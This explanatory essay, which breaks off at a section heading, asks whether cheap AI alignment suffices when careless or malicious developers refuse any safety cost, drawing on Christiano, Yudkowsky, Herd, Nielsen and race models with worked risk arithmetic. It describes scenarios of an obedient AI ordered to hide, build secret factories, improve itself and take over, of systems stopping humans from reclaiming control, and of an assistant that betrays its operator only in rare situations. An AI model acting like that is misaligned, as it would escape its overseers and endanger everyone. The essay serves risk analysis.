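# Whether cheap AI alignment is enough when some developers will not pay for safety

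## What the alignment tax is and who might refuse to pay it

The alignment tax is the extra money, computing power, time or lost performance involved in building an AI system that tries to do what its operators want, compared with building an equally capable system that does not. AI companies compete hard, and a company may well skip a safety measure that would set it back a year. Much AI safety research therefore tries to make the tax small, in the hope that developers will then choose aligned systems. But it may not be enough for most developers to do so. If a single powerful system in careless or hostile hands can cause a catastrophe, then a developer that refuses even a trivial tax puts everyone at risk.

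In the narrow sense used here, an AI system is aligned with an operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants, a definition from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). The definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. If a system buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it was trying to please the operator. An aligned system can also misjudge a moral question or build an unaligned AI by mistake. Researchers often call this property intent alignment, to distinguish it from the more ambitious aim of giving a system good values. Christiano acknowledges that the definition is imprecise, since nobody knows exactly how to apply words like "trying" to a machine.

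An unaligned system pursues aims its operators did not intend. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why that could be much worse than having one bad employee. He pictured a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking and run most of the militaries, which would be like having ten bad employees for every human. People who noticed things going wrong might have no other way to get the work done, or the systems might by then be able to stop them from taking the work back. Christiano guessed that alignment failures make the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation.

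### What counts as a cost

The alignment tax includes extra developer time and lost performance as well as money, according to the entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into performance taxes (the aligned model does worse than an unaligned one would), development taxes (researchers' time, computing power, payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the weeks or months it takes to turn a raw model into one fit to release). Which of these matters most depends on the developer. A company with plenty of cash and a rival close behind may readily pay for human feedback but find a three-month delay unacceptable.

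The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system does not reduce its performance, so the entry concludes that nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other extreme, which the entry calls "Max Tax", alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. The entry expects the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

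The alignment tax might also be negative, since aligning a system could make it more useful, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues. This is easy to believe of chatbots, because one that tries to follow instructions is a better product than one that rambles. It is harder to say whether this stays true of much more capable systems, and *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* raises the possibility that the tax is negative only for a time.

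Measurements so far cover pieces of the tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to handle malicious requests safely, defines its "safety tax" as the loss of reasoning performance against the model before safety training. If $J_r(\theta_0)$ is the original model's reasoning performance and $J_r(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the definition amounts to

$$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\bigr).$$

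By this measure, a model that reasons as well as before has incurred no tax. The measure is simple, but it leaves out everything Leike lists under development and delay, and it concerns safe answers to malicious prompts rather than trying to do what the operator wants. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the loss of capability as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. It also gives a reason to doubt that the total tax will ever reach zero. Securing a model requires someone to find its failures, correct them and check the corrections, even when the finished model loses no capability. In the paper's experiments on models with three billion parameters or more, evaluation took 45 to 71 percent of the processor time, and the paper counted none of that time in its measure of the tax.

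### Paying the tax or shrinking it

Christiano gave the idea its usual form in a 2019 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference. He posted the slides that year as *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), and the talk appeared as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020). In the talk, he offers two ways of dealing with the tax.

One way to deal with the alignment tax is to make developers willing to pay it. The EA Forum's entry on the term divides this into persuading individual actors and coordinating so that a whole group can pay together. The other way is to reduce the tax. Researchers can develop designs that are easy to align from the start, such as systems whose beliefs people can read, until they are competitive with other designs, or they can find ways to align the designs companies already use.

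*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes the latter route. It adds synthetic data to a model's training data, with no new algorithm or architecture, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique that is simple to install and reduces capability only slightly. Most work on shrinking the tax rests on that premise, which is surely right for most developers.

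Suppose a company can train a new model for a billion dollars if it does not care whether the model is aligned. An aligned model of the same ability costs more. The alignment tax, *t*, is the extra cost, including delays and other losses converted into money. Each developer has a maximum tax, *w*, that it would accept, and it builds the aligned model when *t* is no greater than *w*.

Suppose developer A has a *w* of 200 million dollars, B has 30 million, and C has zero. At a tax of 300 million, nobody pays. If research lowers the tax to 100 million, A pays, and at 20 million B pays too. Cutting the tax further to 20,000 dollars saves A and B money but doesn't change what C does, because C won't pay any positive tax. At a tax of zero, C has no reason to prefer either model. Only a negative tax would give C a reason to choose the aligned model, and only if C notices the advantage and believes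 in it.

Of Christiano's two approaches, cheaper alignment lowers *t*, while persuasion, agreements and fines raise *w*. As long as *t* stays above zero, only raising *w* can help with C.

### Four kinds of developer

A developer like A is willing: it thinks the danger real and would bear a noticeable cost to avoid it, whatever its rivals do.

B may think the danger just as real, with only competition holding it back. Perhaps it would spend 200 million dollars if its rivals did the same, but will spend only 30 million because they might not. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats competition as the main reason to worry about the tax, since companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford a large one. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, goes further and argues that even if a solution to alignment were known, developers might not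 use it in the systems that need it. Being first is worth so much that developers rush, and one that slows down for safety risks losing the lead to a less careful rival.

A reader of that post objected that a company with the lead in AI and a working alignment method would certainly use the method, because failing to apply a solution is as deadly as not having one. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes the company believes unaligned systems are deadly.

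The careless developer wishes nobody harm, but it does not believe in the danger or has never thought about it. Its *w* is zero because it sees no reason to pay for safety. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes an enormous gap on this question among distinguished scientists and technologists, and argues that many of them dismiss the whole danger because they find the idea of an AI escaping control implausible. Some of the people who run AI projects presumably share that view.

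The malicious developer wants its system to do harm, or to seize power on the developer's behalf. Nielsen's example of a group that wanted to do harm is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific training. Its leaders predicted an apocalypse and then tried to cause one. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. According to a historian Nielsen cites, the police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. The group's attacks killed only dozens because it was not very good at carrying them out. Far more people want power over others than want to end the world, and Nielsen thinks the desire for power is the more general worry.

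The non-payers are the careless and malicious developers, who will accept no extra cost for alignment, however small. Real developers, whose products already differ measurably in how they behave, will not fit these categories quite so neatly. For example, a company might spend freely on human feedback but refuse even a week's delay.

### An obedient system in bad hands

Careless and malicious developers are dangerous for different reasons. A careless developer may end up with an unaligned system, and the harm then comes from aims that no human chose. A malicious developer's own aims cause the harm, and the system may carry them out faithfully. A system that does so is aligned by Christiano's definition, because it is trying to do what its operator wants.

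Nielsen imagines a cultist who asks a superhuman AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola, and to help release it. Today's commercial models try to refuse such requests because the companies that made them want them to, and the cultist is only a customer. If the cult had its own system, it would be the operator, and a refusal would be an alignment failure that the cult would want to fix.

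The label "non-payer" doesn't quite fit malicious developers. One that wants only destruction may not mind losing control of its system, but one that wants to rule has good reason to want an obedient system and might pay a lot for it. Neither will pay to protect everyone else. Cheap alignment helps the would-be ruler, since a high tax would at least have made a reliable weapon expensive. Herd (2024) builds a scenario on this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, arguing that the first systems with general human ability will probably follow orders, partly because obedience is easier to build than good values and partly because the people in charge like power. In the scenario, more and more people then come to own such systems, until one of them orders a system to hide, improve itself and take over.

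How much alignment research adds to this danger is open to dispute. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that alignment could in principle be achieved without increasing that risk. For example, a system with good values of its own would refuse to help the cultist no matter who owned it, but a malicious developer will not choose to build such a system.

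It may not have to build anything. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and modifying one can be very cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an existing open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent. If Developer A from the earlier example pays 100 million dollars to align its model and then releases the parameters, a stranger could remove the model's refusals for a few hundred dollars and still have a model that follows instructions.

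The time available to react depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher long known for gloomier views, would see a good chance of this taking only about a month. In a takeoff of a month, one developer may get so far ahead that all that matters is whether it paid the alignment tax. Over several years, many developers reach dangerous levels of ability at around the same time. That makes it likelier that at least one of them hasn't paid the tax, but it also gives the others longer to prepare. Herd doubts that in a slow takeoff the leaders would manage a pivotal act, meaning a single large action, done with an aligned AI, that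 prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic one.

Suppose the research succeeds and the alignment tax falls to a small positive amount. Every developer that wants to align its systems now does so, including those that competition had previously stopped, but a few careless developers and a few malicious ones still do not. The low tax might be sufficient, because developers with aligned systems are now numerous and well equipped enough to contain the rest. It might help without being sufficient, so that something else has to restrain the remaining developers. Or it might help little, because a single developer with unaligned systems can undo the safety the others achieved.

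## The argument that one developer who refuses is enough

The pessimistic view of cheap alignment rests on five premises:

1. Several developers, and eventually many, will be able to build AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. At least one of them will be a non-payer. However cheap alignment becomes, it will deploy a dangerous system, meaning either an unaligned one or an obedient one with harmful orders.
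3. One dangerous system can cause a catastrophe even when most powerful systems are aligned and their owners use them for defence.
4. Nobody will stop the non-payer beforehand, whether by force, by law or by keeping it short of computing power.
5. All this will stay true for long enough that the non-payer gets its chance.

If all five are true, a catastrophe is likely even when the alignment tax is nearly zero.

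The premises are all empirical. Part of the second is true by the definition of a non-payer, but whether anyone able to build such a system fits that definition is a question of fact. A critic needs to defeat only one premise, and some are weaker than others. It is hard to deny that careless people exist. The claim that one system could overwhelm a world full of aligned ones is much bolder, and nobody has been able to test it.

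The argument also applies to technologies other than AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two panes of glass. Most people would never do it, but some would, out of hatred, greed or curiosity. He expects they would destroy many cities even if governments confiscated glass and batteries and kept everyone under surveillance.

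Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it "the apocalyptic residual". They are dangerous because states cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes, and because countries have no reliable way to solve problems that need them all to act together. This means it doesn't help much that nearly everyone else behaves well. The AI version of the argument applies to a larger group, because a careless developer can cause the disaster without wanting to.

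The more damage one use of a technology does, the fewer people need access to it to cause devastation. Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A technology that wrecked one city per use would have to be used a great many times to reach that threshold, but if a single use could kill billions, a handful of people with access would be enough. He leaves open whether any such technology can be discovered, though he thinks it unreasonable to feel confident that none can. He adds that a vulnerability can disappear once protection becomes affordable.

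### Ever weaker developers

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument about AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad ability at or above the human level, will kill everyone. His fourth point is that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. Developers with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power will then follow. If the strongest developers all agree to hold back, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

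Yudkowsky's fifth point is that building only weak, harmless systems is not enough, because a harmless system does nothing about the rival that builds a dangerous one six months later. Harmlessness alone is easy to achieve, he argues, since even a sponge is harmless. His example of such a rival was Facebook's AI research group, whose leaders he considered openly scornful of safety, so he had a careless developer in mind rather than a malicious one. He then argues that somebody must use an aligned system to stop all the others.

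The growing number of developers matters so much to him because each additional developer makes it more likely that at least one will refuse to pay for safety. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 5 percent with one developer, about 26 percent with six, and 92 percent with fifty.

AI capabilities seem to spread quickly at present. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In August 2025, it estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than 2,500 dollars could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

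If lags like these persist at dangerous levels of ability, Yudkowsky's two years will be an overestimate. But running a model costs far less than training one. Someone with a gaming card can run such a model only if a company has paid to train it and then chosen to release its parameters, and governments can influence that choice. A four-month lag also means that the leading developers still have slightly better models than those behind them.

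Some alignment researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, doubt both points. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team rated each item on Yudkowsky's list, and his fourth and fifth points were among the most controversial. In three comments on the fourth point, researchers wrote that it was "unclear" whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI, and in another, a researcher mostly rejected Yudkowsky's claim that it couldn't. One researcher thought that an agreement among Western laboratories alone might be enough to end the most dangerous period, or at least to gain time. One objection to the fifth point was that fairly narrow AI could help people cooperate.

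The same researchers mostly accepted another of Yudkowsky's claims, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. This is close to the third premise, but the claim they rated doesn't mention other, aligned superintelligences that might stop it. They also listed the extra cost of an aligned AGI among the questions their disagreements depended on. Eight people at one company are a small sample, but their answers suggest that someone can take the danger of a single system very seriously and still doubt that the world is helpless to prevent it.

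The case for expecting at least one careless developer is easier to make. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices. He says that many of those a safety law would bind don't believe that AI systems might escape control, or that AI will become powerful enough for it to matter. He also cites companies that have been negligent about the sexualisation of children in their current models, and doubts that they would do better with a more abstract danger. He is judging his competitors, which is a reason for some caution, but the disbelief he describes is not hard to find in public.

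### Obedient systems that spread

Yudkowsky worries mainly about systems that nobody controls. Seth Herd's scenario can happen even if alignment never fails, because obedient systems spread until one owner orders a takeover. None of the early owners stops the spread. In a slow takeoff, they would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then monitor the whole world, which could fail or set off a nuclear war. Most people in charge of a company also lack the nerve to try.

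Herd imagines that the attacking system would first build hidden factories that copy themselves, underground if necessary or even away from Earth. It would use them to make itself more intelligent and to develop new weapons until it had an attack that would work. He compares the owners' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others although all would be better off if nobody did. This one has many players, their number keeps rising, and they play only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal in a later round.

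A reader of Herd's post objected that two of its steps conflict. If whoever attacks first wins, the first owner of an AGI could have attacked and prevented the rest. If such an attack is too hard for the first owner, a later owner shouldn't expect to win either. Herd answered that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. Decent leaders may put it off until it would be even bloodier, and then the worst owner may be the one who attacks.

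Given this reply, the scenario is still possible, but only if an attack is harmful enough that responsible owners hold back and easy enough that an irresponsible one succeeds. That is quite possible, since someone who doesn't mind killing millions of people has more options. An attacker that wants only destruction has an even easier task, because it doesn't need to hold on to anything afterwards.

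Herd also considers nuclear weapons, which nine states possess without having destroyed one another. This reassures him only a little, because nine is a small number. Another reader suggested that deterrence might be stronger with larger numbers, because everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor. But deterrence requires the others to know who is preparing an attack, or at least who carried it out, and Herd's attacker is in hiding. After the discussion, he concluded that a handful of systems controlled by a few governments could probably coexist for a time, but not forever. He hoped those governments would be frightened enough to agree to ban further AGI projects worldwide and to enforce the ban with the systems they had.

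### Power, whoever holds it

Yudkowsky and Herd both picture an AI system taking over, either on its own initiative or under orders. Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to centre the argument on a takeover. He focuses instead on the power that superhuman AI would confer, because a person could use that power as destructively as an escaped machine could.

He worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one yet. Candidates include the cultist's virus and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so that immune systems might fail to recognise them. Several scientists who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up because of this danger. If such recipes exist, people might take centuries to find them without AI, or never find them, but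 superhuman AI could find them quickly and help people with little training carry them out.

Nielsen doubts that developers can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. The physics behind nuclear weapons also led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine. A developer that only wants its system to understand the world as well as possible has a clear target, but one that wants a safe system must decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armies, open-source groups and consumer companies will decide this differently. He therefore calls alignment an unstable situation, "ripe for proliferation".

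As the ability to cause a catastrophe spreads, the kind of person who has it could also change. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist, with a good career and a lot to lose. Amodei argues that people with the ability have tended to lack the motive for this reason, and that an AI system anyone can rent would change this by giving the ability to disturbed or malicious people who could never have acquired it themselves. On this view, the people who gained the ability later would be more dangerous than those who had it first.

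Nielsen concludes, uncomfortably for alignment researchers, that their work speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Companies will pay for much of this work anyway because customers and governments want well-behaved products, and those products attract money that funds further development. His main example is a training method based on human ratings of a model's answers, which Christiano began to develop in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT polite enough to be a huge success, and that success helped start the present race. Meanwhile, nobody has much incentive to pay for the rest of what safety requires, such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies.

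Nielsen most respects the objection that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. On this view, they would control DNA synthesis equipment, for instance, and the police would have superhuman AI too. He agrees that such measures will work well in the short term, but he worries that they take time and that experts can be badly wrong about how much time there is. For example, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

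Nielsen uses fire as an example of a small act with huge results, since anyone can start one for free. In 2014 the United States spent about 273 billion dollars on fire protection and still lost 55 billion to fires. The example shows how expensive protection can be, but it also counts against the idea that one bad actor is always enough to cause a disaster. Cities survive despite matches and arsonists because a single fire rarely destroys a city that has paid for protection. A recipe for ruin would have to be far more destructive than fire, or far harder to guard against.

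He also admits a gap in his argument. The first superhuman AI will probably be extremely expensive, so it won't itself be a cheap recipe for anything. He expects the price to fall, and if it does, his argument holds. How many people can take part in the meantime depends on how fast the price falls.

### A simple model

All three versions leave open how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the risk cheap alignment would remove. A small calculation helps with both. Let $q_i$ be the chance that developer $i$ deploys a dangerous system in a given year, and let $d$ be the chance that such a deployment ends in catastrophe. The developer then gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability $1 - q_i d$. If developers act independently of each other, the chance that all $n$ of them do so is the product of these terms. The risk for the year is therefore

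$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - q_i d),$$

and if nothing changes, the risk over $T$ years is $1 - (1 - R)^T$.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate how long a civilisation survives once biotechnology gives many people the means to end it. If each of $E$ actors has a yearly probability $P$ of using those means, the chance of surviving $y$ years is $(1-P)^{Ey}$. If even one actor has a probability of 1, the chance of survival drops to zero. This is the purest form of the claim that one is enough, and it assumes that every attempt succeeds.

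Now take ten developers. Nine are persuadable and one is a non-payer. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. While the tax is high, each of the nine has a $q$ of 0.3. Once research has made alignment cheap, their $q$ falls to 0.01, which allows for the occasional mistake. The non-payer has a $q$ of 0.5 throughout. If $d$ is 0.2, so that one dangerous deployment in five ends in catastrophe, the yearly risk with a high tax is

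$$1 - (1 - 0.3 \times 0.2)^9 \,(1 - 0.5 \times 0.2) = 1 - 0.94^9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.48.$$

With a low tax it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.2)^9 \,(1 - 0.5 \times 0.2) = 1 - 0.998^9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.12.$$

The same calculation with other values of $d$ gives these results:

| Chance that a dangerous deployment ends in catastrophe ($d$) | Yearly risk, high tax | Yearly risk, low tax | Ten-year risk, high tax | Ten-year risk, low tax |
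|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 54% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 12% | 99.9% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 1.2% | 47% | 11% |

When $d$ is 0.2, cheap alignment removes about three quarters of the yearly risk, but the probability of a catastrophe within ten years is still 71 percent. Perfectly aligning the other nine developers' systems would only lower this to 65 percent, which is the risk from the one developer who refuses. Once most developers align their systems, reducing the alignment tax further can remove little of the remaining risk.

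When $d$ is 1, no defence ever works. Cheap alignment still cuts the yearly risk from 98 to 54 percent, but it makes almost no difference to the risk over ten years. The strictest form of the argument is about this case, and here it is correct.

When $d$ is 0.02, cheap alignment cuts the ten-year risk from 47 to 11 percent, so it is still worth a great deal when defences are good. But even 11 percent is a terrible risk to civilisation. To keep the ten-year risk below 1 percent in this example, defenders would have to stop all but about one in 600 dangerous deployments.

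The number of non-payers matters as much as $d$ does. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) counts an actor that is three times as dangerous as the rest as three ordinary ones, which works as long as the probabilities are small. By that rule, the non-payer in the example counts for about fifty developers that have paid the tax. Without it, the yearly risk at a $d$ of 0.2 would fall from 12 percent to under 2 percent. With six non-payers instead of one, the risk would be 48 percent, the same as before alignment became cheap. Nielsen fears something like this, since alignment work that makes AI more profitable may also bring in more developers.

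Sotos used his arithmetic to argue that superintelligence deserves less attention than biotechnology. Suppose 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. Civilisation's median remaining lifetime is then 231 years, and one more such actor, human or machine, shortens it by 28 days. If 30,000 people have the ability, one more shortens it by less than seven hours. His conclusion depends on how dangerous the newcomer is, and he concedes that a machine with a 5 percent yearly chance of ending civilisation would count as 50,000 biologists. The arithmetic also implies that stopping one developer who will not pay for safety achieves nearly everything if it is the only one, but very little if hundreds of others remain.

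The third factor is how long the danger lasts. At a $d$ of 0.2 and a low tax, the risk is 31 percent over three years and 71 percent over ten. Good defences may not be enough if the danger lasts for decades, since at a $d$ of 0.02 the risk over thirty years is 30 percent. Anyone who expects the world to survive for long with non-payers in it must therefore expect $d$, or the number of non-payers, to keep falling.

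### Where the model fails

Developers influence one another. If the nine fear that a reckless rival is about to overtake them, they may cut corners themselves. If that raised their $q$ from 0.01 to 0.05, the yearly risk in the middle case would rise from 12 to 18 percent, and the non-payer would have added to the risk without deploying anything. An alarming accident could instead frighten careless developers into paying for safety. Sotos left such near misses out of his calculation for simplicity.

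The nine may also fail together. Amodei points out that AI companies largely share their training and alignment techniques, and that these "may fail in a correlated way". Suppose the nine all rely on one method, with a 1 percent chance each year that it fails for all of them at once. This makes the yearly risk in the model slightly lower than before, because there is now one chance of an accident instead of nine. But when the method does fail, the world has nine unaligned systems and no aligned ones to oppose them. Even if that always led to catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 11 percent, still marginally below the original figure. The shared flaw matters more for defence, because anyone relying on the nine to contain the developer who refuses would lose all of them at once.

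The ten-year figures use a single value of $d$, but its true value is unknown. Suppose it is equally likely that a single deployment can never end in catastrophe and that it does so 40 percent of the time. The average is still 0.2, but the ten-year risk with a low tax falls from 71 percent to 46 percent, because in half the cases catastrophe never happens. If the worse possibility is true, the risk is 93 percent. People who compound a guessed yearly risk over many years tend to forget this uncertainty, so their totals come out too high.

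A single value of $d$ for every developer is unrealistic too. A cult running a year-old model on a few graphics cards is less likely to succeed than a large company at the frontier, so a non-payer's $d$ should depend on how far behind it is. It also depends on what the other developers do. If cheap alignment gave defenders many more trustworthy systems, and those systems lowered $d$ from 0.2 to 0.02, the yearly risk would fall from 48 percent to 1.2 percent instead of 12 percent. Cheap alignment would then do far more good than the model implies. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects much less from the defenders, arguing that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, partly because attack can be easier than defence and partly because people would not trust even a good system enough.

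## What a lower tax changes among developers

In the example of ten developers, cheap alignment made nine of them thirty times less likely to deploy a dangerous system. Real companies may respond less strongly. A company that can buy the same safety for half the price might buy more of it, but it might instead keep the money or use the time it saves to get ahead of a rival.

### Racing at the expense of safety

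*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

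A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk of *ε* to the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so every team settles on

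$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{en}\right).$$

More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. With five teams, and *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

Total safety costs a team one point of score. If alignment research halved that cost, differences in capability would matter twice as much by comparison, which has the same effect as doubling *µ*. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely fixes *µ*, and that the best anyone could do was to steer research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage. Lowering the alignment tax is one way to do that. For five teams with an *e* of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

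| Cost of total safety, in points | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1/2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1/5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 1/10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

A lower tax helps whatever the teams know about each other, but it helps least when they know the most. If capabilities are public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race stays dangerous even when the tax is low. AI companies publish test scores with most of their releases, so they are probably closer to this case than to the one where teams know the least about each other.

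All these teams want to avoid a disaster, but a careless developer doesn't expect one, so it would choose a safety level of zero whatever the tax. A lower tax still reduces the advantage it gains by doing so. Suppose two teams have capabilities that vary between 0 and 1, and one takes every precaution while the other takes none. If full safety takes a full point off the careful team's capability, the careless team always wins. If it takes off half a point, the careless team wins 87.5 percent of the time, and if it takes off a tenth of a point, just under 60 percent. The careless team's chances never fall below even, but the careful team can win once the tax is below a full point. This matters a great deal if only the winner can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, and less if the loser can cause one too.

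### When the saving goes into speed

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy as much computing power as they like and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that spends $X_p$ on performance and $X_s$ on safety gets

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}.$$

A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are *s*, so its chance of causing one is 1/(1 + *s*). *A* and *B* measure how productive its spending is, and *α* and *β* measure how well that spending scales. The safety tax is *θ*, and when it is positive, better performance makes a system harder to keep safe.

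In a case simple enough to solve by hand, two identical developers face a *θ* of zero, both kinds of spending have square-root returns, and a developer loses only the prize in a disaster. Each starts with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and research then makes safety spending ten times as productive. If neither changed its budget, that chance would fall to 2.4 percent. But each developer now has less danger left to remove and more reason to race for a prize that is more likely to survive, so it cuts its safety spending by more than two thirds and raises its performance spending by 43 percent. The chance still falls, but to 4.3 percent rather than 2.4 percent.

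Cheaper computing power can even make a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues find that it makes identical developers safer only when the tax *θ* is below *α*/*β*. When the tax is higher, performance grows faster than safety. Subsidising the more cautious developer doesn't reliably help either. A very large subsidy puts it so far ahead that it can prioritise safety without losing its lead, but a small one, given to a developer only somewhat more cautious than its rivals, often makes the race more dangerous.

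Safe developers may lose more from being slower than from paying for safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which unsafe teams avoid a fee that safe teams pay and also develop faster. Teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, so an unsafe team that is twice as fast as a safe one gets two thirds of it, even if the fee is zero.

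Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the value of time. In an illustrative baseline, three companies each devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research and race through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every company had to devote 25 percent to safety, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes into capability research would stretch takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. The difference is so large partly because Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers normally learn requires only time, not dedicated computing power, and that the other half has diminishing returns. If alignment research turned out to depend mainly on computing power, devoting more of it to safety would be much more effective.

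A developer's willingness to pay may also change during a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, under three levels of personal risk. Falling behind drove people to choose unsafe development. A company that would accept a 30-million-dollar tax while level with its rivals might refuse the same tax after falling behind.

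Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a more hopeful possibility, a "rushed reasonable developer" that understands the danger but has, say, a reckless competitor a year behind it. This developer picks the precautions that remove the most risk for the resources they take, so it can remove more risk when precautions take fewer resources. If each further gain in progress matters less to it than the last, anything that makes it more productive also leads it to put more resources into safety. Other companies adopt precautions mainly to satisfy regulators, staff or the public. They may pass over an effective technique that takes few resources in favor of one that looks better to those audiences.

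### When aligned systems sell better

A careless developer will still adopt alignment if its customers insist on it. Jensen and colleagues allow *θ* to be zero or negative for this reason. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was both capable and safe. Its manufacturer therefore has a commercial reason to make it safe, even if it isn't concerned about the future of humanity.

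Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that training chatbots on human ratings has improved their summaries of text and also made them more likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer that wants only better summaries may therefore build much of what it needs for safety as well.

But customers reward only what they can see, and as Guest and colleagues note, it is easier to tell that a system has become more useful than that it has become less likely to cause a catastrophe. An assistant that would betray its operator only in some rare situation sells as well as one that never would. Developers may also capture much of the value of their systems while bearing only part of the harm from a disaster. The market can therefore give a careless developer a reason to fix everyday disobedience, but little reason to look for hidden or unusual failures.

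For this reason, Guest and colleagues want governments and charities to fund alignment work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it improves usefulness. Their examples include detecting when a system starts to behave in a new way, and deliberately building small misaligned models to study. If such work never improves the product, its tax stays positive and careless developers will ignore it.

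### How cheaper alignment can backfire

Progress on alignment can also increase the danger. Guest and colleagues worry, as Nielsen does, that it speeds up AI development as a whole, and they describe three other problems.

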